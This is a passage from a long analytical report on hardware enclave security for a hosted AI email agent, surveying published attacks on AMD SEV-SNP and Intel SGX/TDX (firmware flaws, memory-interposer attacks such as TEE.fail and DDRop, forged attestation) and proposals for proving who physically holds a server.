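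AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that was mitigated in 2021 and does not work on firmware from version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. Shen and Qin reported the second step on April 8, 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attacker must carry out the first step before the second.

This reply seems to me circular in its logic, so it deserves spelling out.

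The 2021 fix did not stop an operator from installing the older firmware, since the read-only start-up code still accepts it. Users were safe because a chip with old firmware could not sign as if it had new firmware. BadFuse removes that obstacle and lets the operator put any version number in the report, so AMD cannot exclude the attack by relying on that number.

Shen and Qin suggest adding write protection to the fuses, which would require new hardware. They also suggest deriving the signing keys from the firmware's content as well as its version number. Newer firmware could then no longer use older keys, and AMD could no longer release two builds under one version number. Neither change would repair chips already in use. AMD could revoke the certificate of a chip it knew to be compromised, but an operator who has extracted a seed has no reason to report it. AMD certifies each product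 line under its own root key, so a verifier can refuse all Milan chips, compromised or not. Milan is the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

### Attacks on the Infinity Fabric

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, the Infinity Fabric. This network carries data between the cores, memory, devices and security processor, and configuration registers determine where each request goes. Ordinary servers trust the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) to set these registers. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, yet both can still change the configuration, according to XCA, an ETH Zurich group's website about what the group calls interconnect corruption attacks. The security processor sets up an enclave's protections by reading and writing memory. If the operator can redirect those reads and writes,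 the protections may never take effect.

*RMPocalypse*, an earlier paper by the same group (2025), showed that overwriting eight bytes of the ownership table during start-up was enough to compromise the whole table.

The Fabricked attack became public in April 2026. AMD's firmware did not check that the routing settings were locked, so an operator could leave the ownership table uninitialised. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde report in *FABRICKED* that they could read and write anywhere in a victim's memory and forge attestation reports. They confirmed the attack on the fifth generation, according to Tom's Hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and lists fixes for the third, fourth and fifth generations. AMD released the fixes to server makers between November 26 and December 15, 2025.

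The BreakFAST attack followed in May. It exploited the security processor's use of full privileges even for routine memory access, which the operator could redirect to the chip's own configuration. XCA's *BreakFAST* reports forging attestation and enabling debugging in a virtual machine whose policy forbade it, with a 100 percent success rate on one fourth-generation and one fifth-generation chip. AMD (2026) assigned CVE-2025-61972, rated 8.5, to possible code execution on the security processor, which affects the fourth and fifth generations, and CVE-2025-61971, rated 5.9, to the memory routing flaw, which also affects the third. The fixes came out on the same days as those for Fabricked.

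In Staleus, which AMD disclosed in June, the hypervisor could make the security processor ignore recent data in the main cores' caches and work from outdated copies in memory. AMD and the researchers disagree about the attack's impact and difficulty. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* (CVE-2025-54509) describes a possible loss of integrity on the fourth and fifth generations and says the attack depends on a race condition that requires precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* reports full read and write access to the victim's memory and a 100 percent success rate without stepping through the victim's code. If the attack never failed in the tests, the timing cannot be much of an obstacle. AMD again released the fixes in November and December 2025.

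The attack in XCA's *Mior* (2026) defeats the same start-up process in another way. The security processor reads and writes a device instead of main memory, but its checks still pass. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers read and changed a virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced reports with the measurement of a harmless one. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a device such as a graphics card, which servers for AI work usually contain. The researchers tested one fifth-generation chip and consider the third and fourth generations potentially affected. AMD lists firmware for the security processor dated August 12, 2026, and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December.

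XCA expresses doubt that anyone can test or formally verify the whole configuration of such a network, because it spans dozens of interdependent components. The record so far supports that view, since the fix for Fabricked left another route open and Mior worked on chips with that fix.

Intel's TDX has no comparable series of attacks against it, but this is weaker evidence of its security than it seems. XCA says that Staleus does not apply to TDX, which does not base its security on a separate processor of this kind. It is not known whether an attack like BreakFAST would work on TDX, because researchers have not fully studied Intel's internal connections.

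### What leaks while the isolation holds

Side channels can leak an enclave's data even when its isolation is intact. One comes from SEV-SNP's encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. A hypervisor that can read the ciphertext can therefore see when a value changes and when it changes back. If the email agent stores in memory whether the user has approved a draft, the operator might be able to track that value. Shen and Qin cite work that used this channel against constant-time cryptography, which is written so that its timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret. Unmitigated Risk records HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights through ciphertext. AMD's recent chips have an option that hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

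TDXRay (2026) describes an attack that recovers the prompts users send to a language model. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, researchers from UC San Diego, CISPA and Google reconstructed prompts word for word from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX, without breaking any encryption. They did this by watching how the tokenizer used the processor's cache. A tokenizer is the program that cuts a prompt into words and fragments of words and looks up a number for each before the model processes it. Which parts of memory it uses depends on the text, so its cache use can reveal the prompt. The blog gives no error rate, so "word for word" may describe the best cases.

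For the email agent, this kind of leak would be nearly as bad as a broken enclave, because every email it handles goes into a prompt. A protected GPU would not help if the tokenizer runs on the main processor, as it usually does. The password is safer, as long as it never enters a prompt.

*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data that the processor failed to clear from its cache. The team read a virtual machine's saved register values and obtained a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test machine's kernel to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attack could instead use an existing technique for stepping through a virtual machine. An operator with such a key could decrypt the user's documents stored on the operator's disk. The team also recovered decrypted microcode. AMD assigned the number CVE-2026-40671, listed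 microcode dated August 12 and planned platform firmware for November.

AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who used the processor's controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth to spy on virtual machines. AMD considers all of those techniques outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP. It regards PowerHooK, which recovers parts of encryption keys from the processor's power readings, as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and points to a configuration that SEV-SNP supports.

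The dividing line appears to be between data that the hardware exposes, as in SKYFALL, and data that an observer infers from how a program uses shared resources. This is sensible for a chip maker, since programs on one processor will always affect one another a little. But it means that the chip maker will not patch some leaks, and only the software inside the enclave can close them. Developers of small cryptographic libraries have long written constant-time code for this reason. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a tokenizer, an agent framework and everything else in a confidential virtual machine.

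### When a patch is enough

When chip makers accept that an attack exposes a flaw, they commonly respond that a fix exists and that the attestation report shows whether the operator has installed it. In 2025, AMD told customers this about a microcode flaw, CVE-2024-56161. This is a good answer because an enclave's user can check that the machine has been updated, while customers of an ordinary cloud service have to take the company's word for it.

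If the email agent runs on a fifth-generation AMD chip, the laptop should require security firmware version 5 or later and microcode version 0x51 or later (0x4E on the denser model), according to AMD's bulletins on Fabricked and StackWarp. An operator must keep the older firmware to use Fabricked, but the laptop rejects reports signed with that version's key. This defense is enough when AMD knows of the flaw, the operator has installed the fix, the verifier requires it, and the root seed is still secret.

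A verifier can require only fixes that have been released. An AMD package of November 26, 2025 fixed Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus on the fifth generation, but a user who required it from that day would still have accepted machines vulnerable to Mior until the following August. Users also learn about fixes late, because AMD and the researchers keep a flaw confidential while server makers prepare updates. AMD published its bulletin on Fabricked about four months after the last of the main fixes, and its bulletin on StackWarp six months after the microcode fix. A verifier that always requires the newest version therefore gets the benefit of such fixes months before one that waits for a bulletin.

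AMD has also been wrong about which chips need a fix. SKYFALL builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks, an older group of leaks disclosed in July 2025. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD had said two of these leaks did not affect its fifth-generation chips, and has now corrected this. Microcode for those chips appeared in September 2026, more than fourteen months after the first disclosure. Google's customers also have to update the operating system inside their virtual machines. A new kernel normally changes an enclave's measurement, so the developer has to publish new reference values too.

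Even when a fix exists, the attestation report may not show it clearly. AMD lists the required version numbers for Fabricked, with an additional flag on Milan. For StackWarp, it added version numbers six weeks after publishing the bulletin, but gives none for the EPYC 8004 series. The Staleus bulletin has none. AMD removed those for BreakFAST on September 24, 2026, and its table now reads "N/A". The fixes for all three Infinity Fabric attacks of that winter shipped in the same round of packages, so a verifier might use the Fabricked version numbers for the other two, but AMD does not say this is safe.

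### Secret Network and the cost of waiting

Secret Network shows what can happen between the discovery of a flaw and the day verifiers start rejecting machines that have it. It is a blockchain, a ledger that many independent operators maintain, and it encrypts transactions so that the operators cannot read them. Each operator ran an SGX enclave, and every enclave held the same master secret. Researchers publicly disclosed the ÆPIC Leak flaw on August 9, 2022. Intel had known of it since December 2021, but its attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines to give manufacturers time to update. Intel did not plan to reject them until March 2023.

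*How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes an attack on Secret Network in which researchers bought a vulnerable PC from an inexpensive, widely available line. They registered it with the network by following the public instructions, and it passed attestation. They then extracted the network's master secret from the PC, which can decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began. Secret Network froze new registrations on October 4, three days after the researchers had confirmed the problem, and Intel brought its date forward to November 29. The network's developers estimate that about 4 percent of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but this excludes anyone who prepared an attack covertly. Whether anyone else took the secret is unknown. People who rented cloud machines could not have mounted this attack, but the cloud company's administrators plausibly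 could have.

The network was also vulnerable because every enclave held the same secret. A breach of the least secure machine could expose transactions across the whole network, and past transactions could not be made private again. A company that gives one decryption key to hundreds of servers running its agents would face the same risk.

Some verifiers accept outdated machines on purpose. The same researchers studied PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect the keys for high-definition films. Its maker, CyberLink, allowed outdated computers because few customers would install a BIOS update to watch a disc. Foreshadow, by then an old attack, therefore still worked. Using one computer's attestation keys, the researchers ran CyberLink's code outside any enclave, and the company's server still sent it the film keys. A business that sells agents will face similar pressure to accept outdated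 machines. Manufacturers took almost two months on average to release BIOS updates for six common SGX flaws, and a strict verifier would have rejected honest operators' machines in the meantime.

Patches cannot help once a root key has leaked. Milan is one case, and Unmitigated Risk describes another from March 2026, when the researcher Ermolov extracted a global SGX key from Gemini Lake, an Intel processor for low-cost computers. Intel cannot replace that key with an update because it is stored in hardware fuses.

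*How Stuff Gets eXposed* advises developers to plan for the next break and not to make the enclave their only defence. Secret Network had done this for part of its system. Its ledger did not depend on SGX for integrity, so the leak threatened the privacy of its users' finances but generally left their funds safe.

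## Attacks by people with physical access

An operator who finds no usable software flaw can still open the server. The ownership tables in AMD's and Intel's processors check requests from software, but they cannot check what happens to data on the wires between the processor and its memory modules, where encryption is the main protection. Anyone with physical access can fit an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, to record or disturb the traffic. Between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, researchers published four attacks of this kind, which together affect nearly every enclave design sold for servers.

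### What server enclaves gave up

The first SGX processors had better protection against such devices. *Secure Content-Based Routing Using Intel Software Guard Extensions* (2017) describes a protected area of 128 MB whose encryption engine also guaranteed integrity and freshness, meaning that the processor would detect data that had been altered or replaced with an old copy. The engine kept a value that reflected the current state of the whole area, and altered or outdated data no longer matched it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the encryption also varied with every write, so a program that wrote the same password to the same place twice would produce two different ciphertexts.

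To provide these guarantees, the processor has to store extra data for all the memory it protects and consult that data as it reads and writes. This was practical for a few hundred megabytes, but a server's confidential virtual machines may need terabytes. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel moved to weaker encryption to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel's own account, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025), describes keeping the protection against software and gaining speed through extra checks in the memory's error-correction data. Those checks stop a hypervisor but not an interposer.

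Server enclaves now encrypt deterministically, so the same data produces the same ciphertext, as the previous section described for SEV-SNP. An attacker who only listens on the wires can sometimes infer a value from these repeats. An attacker who can also interfere may get the processor to accept old data, because old data still decrypts correctly.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, notes that Intel first put SGX in home computers to stop their owners from extracting copyrighted films. Its designers therefore had to plan for an attacker with physical access to the machine. On servers, Intel left physical security to the data centre, but the email agent's user distrusts the company that runs it.

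*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that even with the older design, an attacker listening to the memory bus could follow an enclave's pattern of memory use, because the addresses travelled unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues, citing that work, put the equipment cost at around $170,000. Companies and projects that relied on enclaves often argued that such attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory, but the four recent attacks show that the equipment need not be expensive.

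| Attack | Memory | Equipment and time | Enclaves attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracted protected data |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics; 45 minutes | Intel SGX | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000; three minutes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forged Intel reports; extracted keys from an AMD virtual machine |
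| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts; minutes to install | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and changed memory and forged a measurement on TDX |

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Both of these attacks work on DDR4, the older of the two kinds of memory used in servers. KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, which put the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. According to Sakurai, Battering RAM makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which the attacker uses to extract secrets.

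In 2024, a simpler version of this technique, called BadRAM, broke AMD's enclaves with $10 of equipment. AMD's attestation reports now show whether the machine completed a start-up check for memory modules that misreport their size. A device that behaves normally while the machine starts can pass such a check. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM bypasses the current defences on both Intel's and AMD's processors, and that its interposer can stay inactive to avoid detection.

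Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used WireTap, a passive eavesdropping attack, to recover the signing key from the enclave that signs SGX's attestation reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Anyone with that key can pass off another machine as genuine SGX hardware.

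Intel said the published methods were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, which use DDR4 memory. Newer servers use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap, so for about four weeks an operator could still say that newer hardware avoided the problem.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, from the same two universities, wanted to know whether a hobbyist could afford to attack DDR5. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Goodin reports that the attack takes three minutes and that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase. The device does not have to be reconnected after the attack. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which an operator already has.

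*TEE.fail* (2025) tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, the latest generation of EPYC. It lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the newer Xeon 6 as the Intel platforms that use DDR5.

Attestation was the most valuable target on the Intel machines. Intel's attestation software runs in enclaves on the main processor, so its secrets sit in ordinary memory modules, like any other enclave's data. SGX and TDX both depend on one of these enclaves, which holds a key that Intel has certified for that machine and uses it to certify the attestation key that signs reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the certified key. They could then certify their own attestation key and sign a report with any contents, even one for a program running with no protection.

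The attacked machine was fully patched. Intel gives such a machine its highest trust status, "UpToDate", and the forged reports carried it too. A verifier that requires the newest firmware, as the previous section advises, would still accept the forged reports, because the machine whose key signed them has every update.

The researchers then tried forged reports on copies of systems that people use, keeping the copies separate from the real networks.

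BuilderNet is a network of machines that assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and it handles millions of dollars a month. Anyone who sees a large trade before it goes into a block can profit by placing their own trade ahead of it, which is called frontrunning. BuilderNet runs its software in TDX so that the machines' operators cannot see pending trades or favour their own. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator with a stolen key could join the network and obtain its configuration secrets. Goodin adds that these secrets would let the operator decrypt the confidential trades and reach the wallet that pays Ethereum's validators. The operator could then frontrun the trades without being detected.

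Another test concerned AI more directly. Dstack, a tool from Phala Network, lets developers run existing programs in TDX with few changes, and it can combine TDX with NVIDIA's protected GPUs. A user of such a system wants evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU. The researchers forged the Intel report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. This worked because NVIDIA's reports do not identify the virtual machine that the GPU is serving.

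With these two reports, the researchers ran a chat interface for a language model and a tool for hosting programming notebooks. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any enclave, and the researchers did not own a GPU of the protected kind. For the email agent, this would mean that the user's laptop receives valid reports for both the virtual machine and the GPU while the operator reads every email in plain text.

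For an agent built in the usual way, the forged Intel report is the more serious of the two failures. The user's laptop can check the virtual machine and rely on the measured code inside it to check the GPU. If the report on the virtual machine is forged, the user can't know what code is running there, and so can't trust its check of the GPU. NVIDIA could tie its reports to a particular virtual machine, but the user would still need a way to tell which virtual machine was genuine.

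AMD's attestation fared better. Its chips sign reports in the separate security processor, and Sakurai lists only Intel's SGX and TDX as examples of designs that keep the signing key in main memory. But the data inside an AMD virtual machine was still exposed. AMD's newest processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor to defend against the side channel described in the previous section, but an interposer can still read it. Chuang and colleagues used the ciphertext to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though the code was written to run in constant time. If the email agent proves its identity to other services with such a key, an operator who stole the key could act in the agent's name from any computer.

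Better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have been enough either. TEE.fail showed this by attacking Secret Network's software without the stolen Intel key. The attack read a private key directly out of a node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the nodes share. The 2022 software attack and WireTap had already obtained the same master key.

### DDRop

TEE.fail's equipment could observe DDR5 memory traffic but not change it. It also had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues removed both limits in *DDRop* (2026). Their interposer runs at the memory's full speed and can drop a write, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were new. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, in which nobody can tell that the latest line is missing.

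Freshness checks used to close this gap. In the earlier example of the email agent's recipient list, the ownership table prevents a hypervisor from putting the old list back, but it cannot detect that the new list never reached the memory module.

The parts cost $159 per device when the team made ten, excluding labour and research. Installing the device takes minutes and a single visit. The attacker must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, but can do everything else through software once the device is in place. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, has published the designs, so other attackers would not have to pay for the research again.

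The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones only read data from it. The researchers obtained access to any physical address in the machine's memory and demonstrated two uses of it:

- **Debug mode.** They switched on debugging for somebody else's virtual machine, and each attempt had an even chance of working. The hypervisor could then copy the machine's memory in plain text. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the victim carried on with its attestation status unchanged.
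- **A false measurement.** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted program. Intel's module then issued a valid report containing the false value.

Intel offers a stronger mode for TDX, called cryptographic integrity, that detects tampering with data encrypted under another virtual machine's key. This protects an honest agent's memory from the debugging attack. Attackers can still produce the false measurement, because they do so by changing data that belongs to their own virtual machine. The user therefore still cannot be sure that they have reached the honest agent.

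The results on TDX are the most detailed. De Meulemeester and colleagues also report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX.

### What one stolen key can vouch for

A device that reads one server's memory would ordinarily harm only the people whose data is on that server, but a stolen attestation key does wider damage because it is a short number that the thief can copy to any computer. Goodin points out that even a machine with another company's processor could then produce false reports that Intel's enclaves protect it.

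Suppose the email agent's operator runs a thousand ordinary servers. It could buy one Intel server and extract the key in private. All thousand servers could then run an altered agent that copies every email, and each could answer a user's random number with a freshly signed report. None of them would need an interposer, and an inspector who opened them would find nothing unusual. The equipment would cost the operator about $1,000 in total, plus the price of the Intel server.

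TEE.fail has a similar effect to Shen and Qin's extraction of the root seed from AMD's Milan chips. Their attack relied on flawed start-up code in that generation, whereas TEE.fail works on current, fully patched Intel processors.

Whether a stolen attestation key endangers other people's data depends on what a verifier does with a valid report. If a user's agent runs on an untouched machine in a well-guarded building, a stranger who extracts a key elsewhere does not directly expose that user's data. The data is at risk if the operator, or an intruder on the network, can redirect the user's laptop to the stranger's machine. If a network gives a shared master key to any newcomer with a valid report, as Secret Network did before WireTap, one stolen attestation key is enough to expose everyone's data.

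Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, so a thousand servers using that key to forge reports would all appear to be the same processor. A verifier that compared reports across many users might detect this, but a laptop that checks only its own agent would not. Intel can also revoke the certificate, but Sakurai notes that somebody must first report the theft and that the chip maker may then need time to act.

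DDRop leaves the signing key inside Intel's system, so the attacker has to produce each report with a false measurement on a machine with an interposer in it. This makes the attack harder to scale than one that steals the key, but it also means there is no stolen key to discover and revoke.

### Why the chip makers will not fix it

Intel said that TEE.fail does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. In a later email to Goodin, AMD said that SEV-SNP can mitigate attacks on offline memory, such as reading modules taken from a server, but that it relies on the data centre's other defences to prevent interference with a running machine. NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with protections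 such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. This assurance is weak because the researchers had reached the GPU's users by forging TDX reports.

Cost is part of the reason for this position. Intel told Goodin that full protection against tampering and replay would significantly raise the total cost of ownership, and that it was still looking for a better balance. The limits of microcode updates are another reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that such an update cannot change the memory encryption engine. A fix would need new processors, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix.

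Software can help a little in the meantime. Chuang and colleagues suggested mixing a changing counter into sensitive data before it goes to memory, so that the ciphertext stops repeating. As Goodin describes it, this adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory the data takes up. That may be acceptable for a password or a signing key, but hardly for a language model. The counter would also do little by itself against DDRop, because an old value with an old counter still decrypts correctly.

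The researchers object that people buy enclaves for a purpose that the chip makers' written promises don't cover. Chuang and colleagues observe that the server designs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point about cloud companies, and list who might get the few minutes of physical access that DDRop requires: a technician or contractor with access to the racks, someone who handles the hardware in transit to the data centre, or a government that compels the company to cooperate.

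Several companies have advertised enclaves as protecting against physical attacks. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Meta used similar words. Anthropic said in a post about protecting chat sessions that the enclave includes protections against physical attacks. Goodin counted more than a dozen other organisations that gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. Some companies had added defences. Meta said that its system for WhatsApp would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from an AMD enclave.

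Chip makers can reasonably limit what they defend against, and both Intel and AMD had published their limits before these attacks. But those limits rule out the most attractive claim about the product, that isolation holds against people who can touch the machine. That claim is the first half of the argument's second premise. It is false for the Intel and AMD server enclaves on sale today, so the premise now depends on somebody keeping such people away.

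The email agent's security therefore depends heavily on who operates the server. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and rules about who may open a server, and an employee who wanted to install an interposer would also need control of the hypervisor, so a technician probably could not carry out the attack alone. A small hosting firm, or a developer who runs the agent on its own servers, faces no such obstacles because it owns the machine and can take as long as it likes. The attestation report does not show the user which kind of operator runs the server. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user has no way to verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement.

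### How the networks responded

The problem affected blockchain networks first because many let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere. After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes and restricted the network to a list of known, trusted ones. Crust, another blockchain service, also added mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that several other projects are adopting checks on a machine's location, or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. Such custody endorsements mean the user again has to trust another party.

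Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, denied that TEE.fail affected the network and saw no need for changes. It said that the researchers had tested a non-production copy in a laboratory and that operators of the real network must use approved cloud providers. It added that a forged report would not be enough to join, because the network also checks each machine's IP address against a list.

This is a fair reply about the production system, and it doesn't contradict the researchers' finding that attestation alone would not have kept a malicious operator out. Flashbots says it does not rely on attestation alone. Its protection against physical attack comes from the approved cloud companies, so BuilderNet's users must trust those companies' employees not to tamper with the machines.

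Flashbots wants to open the network to more operators eventually. It is working on a way for machines to prove that they are in an approved data centre, and it supports an effort to build enclave hardware that would withstand physical attacks. It also hopes to rely more on cryptography in the long term. For now, an unknown operator cannot join BuilderNet or Secret Network just by presenting a valid attestation report.

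## Who holds the machine and who made the chip

Guards, locks and staff rules can keep a technician with an interposer away from a server, but an attestation report cannot. Only the company that controls the building can provide these protections, so a user who relies on the second premise needs to know which company that is and has to trust it.

### Isolation, identity and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, separates three claims that discussions of enclaves often merge:

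- Isolation: the hardware keeps other software out of the program's memory.
- Identity: the hardware has recorded which program is running.
- Custody: a known party controls the machine and protects it from tampering.

Chip makers provide evidence of isolation and identity, but they do not vouch for custody because they do not track the chip after selling it. An attestation report contains no evidence of where the processor is, and a chip could not supply that evidence alone (Rezabek, 2026). *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025) gives the example of a router that cannot detect where in a cabinet it sits, so somebody has to look and sign a statement.

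Since WireTap and TEE.fail in 2025, a user can no longer argue that impersonating a sound machine is so hard that a valid report implies one. The Ritual employee gives the example that Google publishes the firmware its confidential virtual machines start with, so anyone can run it on a TDX server at home. The resulting report has the right firmware measurement and a genuine Intel signature, and the measurement doesn't distinguish it from a report made in a Google data centre.

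### Intel's ownership endorsements

A custody endorsement is a signed or witnessed statement of who physically controls a given machine. Intel's proposed form is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains how it would work:

1. A cloud company records the permanent number of every processor it buys.
2. Each server generates an identity number when it first starts. Intel signs a manifest that links this number to the processors inside.
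3. The cloud company checks those processors against its inventory and signs a statement that the server with that identity belongs to it.
4. The server's attestation reports contain the identity. The user's laptop looks for a matching endorsement and finds the owner's name in it.

This also helps against forged reports. A thief who extracts an attestation key from a server at home gets only that server's identity, which no cloud company has endorsed. To pass the check, the thief would need a key from a server inside a guarded building.

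Owners, cloud companies or firms that manage servers for others sign the endorsements, not Intel. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) warn in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. An operator could create a signing key and endorse a server in its own basement. The user's laptop would then receive a valid endorsement from an unknown company and would have to reject it. An endorsement also names only the owner, so the user must find out from another source whether that owner physically secures the server.

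Theft is also a weakness. If a thief restarts an endorsed server without a factory reset, the server keeps its identity and can still pass as a cloud machine. A dishonest data-centre company could also hand over such a server deliberately. Bronk and colleagues provide no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, although the signer can revoke the certificate behind it. They advise short lifetimes, but Intel's software defaults to five years. A factory reset gives the server a new identity and makes its old endorsements useless, so a company can avoid the problem by resetting servers before it sells them.

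POE is not ready for general use. By May 2026, Intel had released a tool that extracted the identity numbers but did not yet produce endorsements, according to Benny_Intel's post *Platform Ownership Endorsements* on Intel's developer forum. The specification by Bronk and colleagues, dated July 2026, is still a working draft. Intel plans to eventually put the endorsement inside the attestation report. The Ritual employee suspects that cloud companies are waiting for this to avoid building the same system twice. AMD has announced no equivalent, though Flashbots sees nothing in the design that only Intel could implement.

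### Witnesses and a second chip

Some hosting companies cannot or will not sign endorsements. The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of companies and blockchain projects, sends witnesses instead. They verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine and record the machine's hardware number in a shared registry. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign each entry and that none can change the registry alone. This replaces trust in one company's signature with trust in a group. The process is slow because somebody has to verify each processor. As of mid-2026, the alliance had no public interface for searching the registry and had not implemented its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring.

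Those cryptographic checks would follow data-centre execution assurance, a protocol that *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research paper with the same name as the alliance, proposed. The protocol adds a second source of signatures, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a security chip, or a software imitation of one, that records what a computer loads as it starts. On a rented physical server, the procedure is as follows:

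1. The server starts in an Intel mode that measures the firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and the TPM records the hashes.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match an approved configuration. A certificate from the data-centre company ties the TPM to its infrastructure.
3. The enclave includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier asks the enclave and the TPM for fresh signed statements, checks both chains of certificates, and compares the start-up measurements that appear in both.

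If the statements come from different machines, the comparison should fail. The protocol also covers the hypervisor, which POE does not. An owner can run a modified hypervisor on an endorsed server and use it for the software attacks described earlier, but this protocol would reveal the change. It requires more of cloud companies, which must give customers access to the TPM and support the measured start. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the matching measurement registers, so it would need a workaround.

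### What each host can show

Users who rent a machine today have to accept whatever evidence its host offers. The entries for Amazon, Microsoft and the independent hosts date from mid-2026.

| Host | Evidence of custody | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Amazon's signature on the attestation document | No memory encryption against Amazon staff with physical access |
| Azure, Intel and AMD | Microsoft's certificate for a virtual TPM | No way to match Microsoft's software layer to its published source |
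| Google Cloud, Intel TDX | Google's public registry of its servers | No source code for the firmware |
| Google Cloud, AMD SEV-SNP | Google's certificate for a virtual TPM, separate from AMD's report | Nothing in AMD's report that identifies Google |
| OVH, OpenMetal | None | Any server with the same chip could produce the report |
| Phala Cloud, on independent hosts | Witnesses from Proof of Cloud | Early and hard to check from outside |

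Amazon's Nitro has the simplest arrangement. One signature covers both the code and the fact that it runs at Amazon, so the user has to trust only Amazon. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* does not count Nitro as a hardware enclave, because it lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's designs.

Azure also identifies itself as the host, but it gives the user a less direct view of the program. Microsoft places its own software between the processor and the customer's operating system, and on TDX the hardware measures that layer. The customer's system appears only in measurements that Microsoft's layer manages. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders cannot rebuild it to confirm that it matches what is running.

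Google has changed the most. In the first half of 2026 it offered no custody statement for ordinary TDX machines, though it did sign tokens for Confidential Space, a managed service that runs only packaged programs. By August it had published a registry of its TDX servers. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes how a verifier takes the server's identifying number from the Intel certificate and looks it up in the registry. The record gives the server's location and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Google also puts a hash of the customer's project, zone and virtual machine number into the attestation report, which ties the report to one customer's machine.

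The sample record in Google's guide is unsigned, so the user's laptop relies on its connection to Google's website. Anyone who wants proof later would have to save the evidence in another way. Google could presumably remove a missing server from the registry at once, which is an advantage over a five-year endorsement. Flashbots has already added the lookup to its verification software but says it would prefer POE because any hosting company could adopt it.

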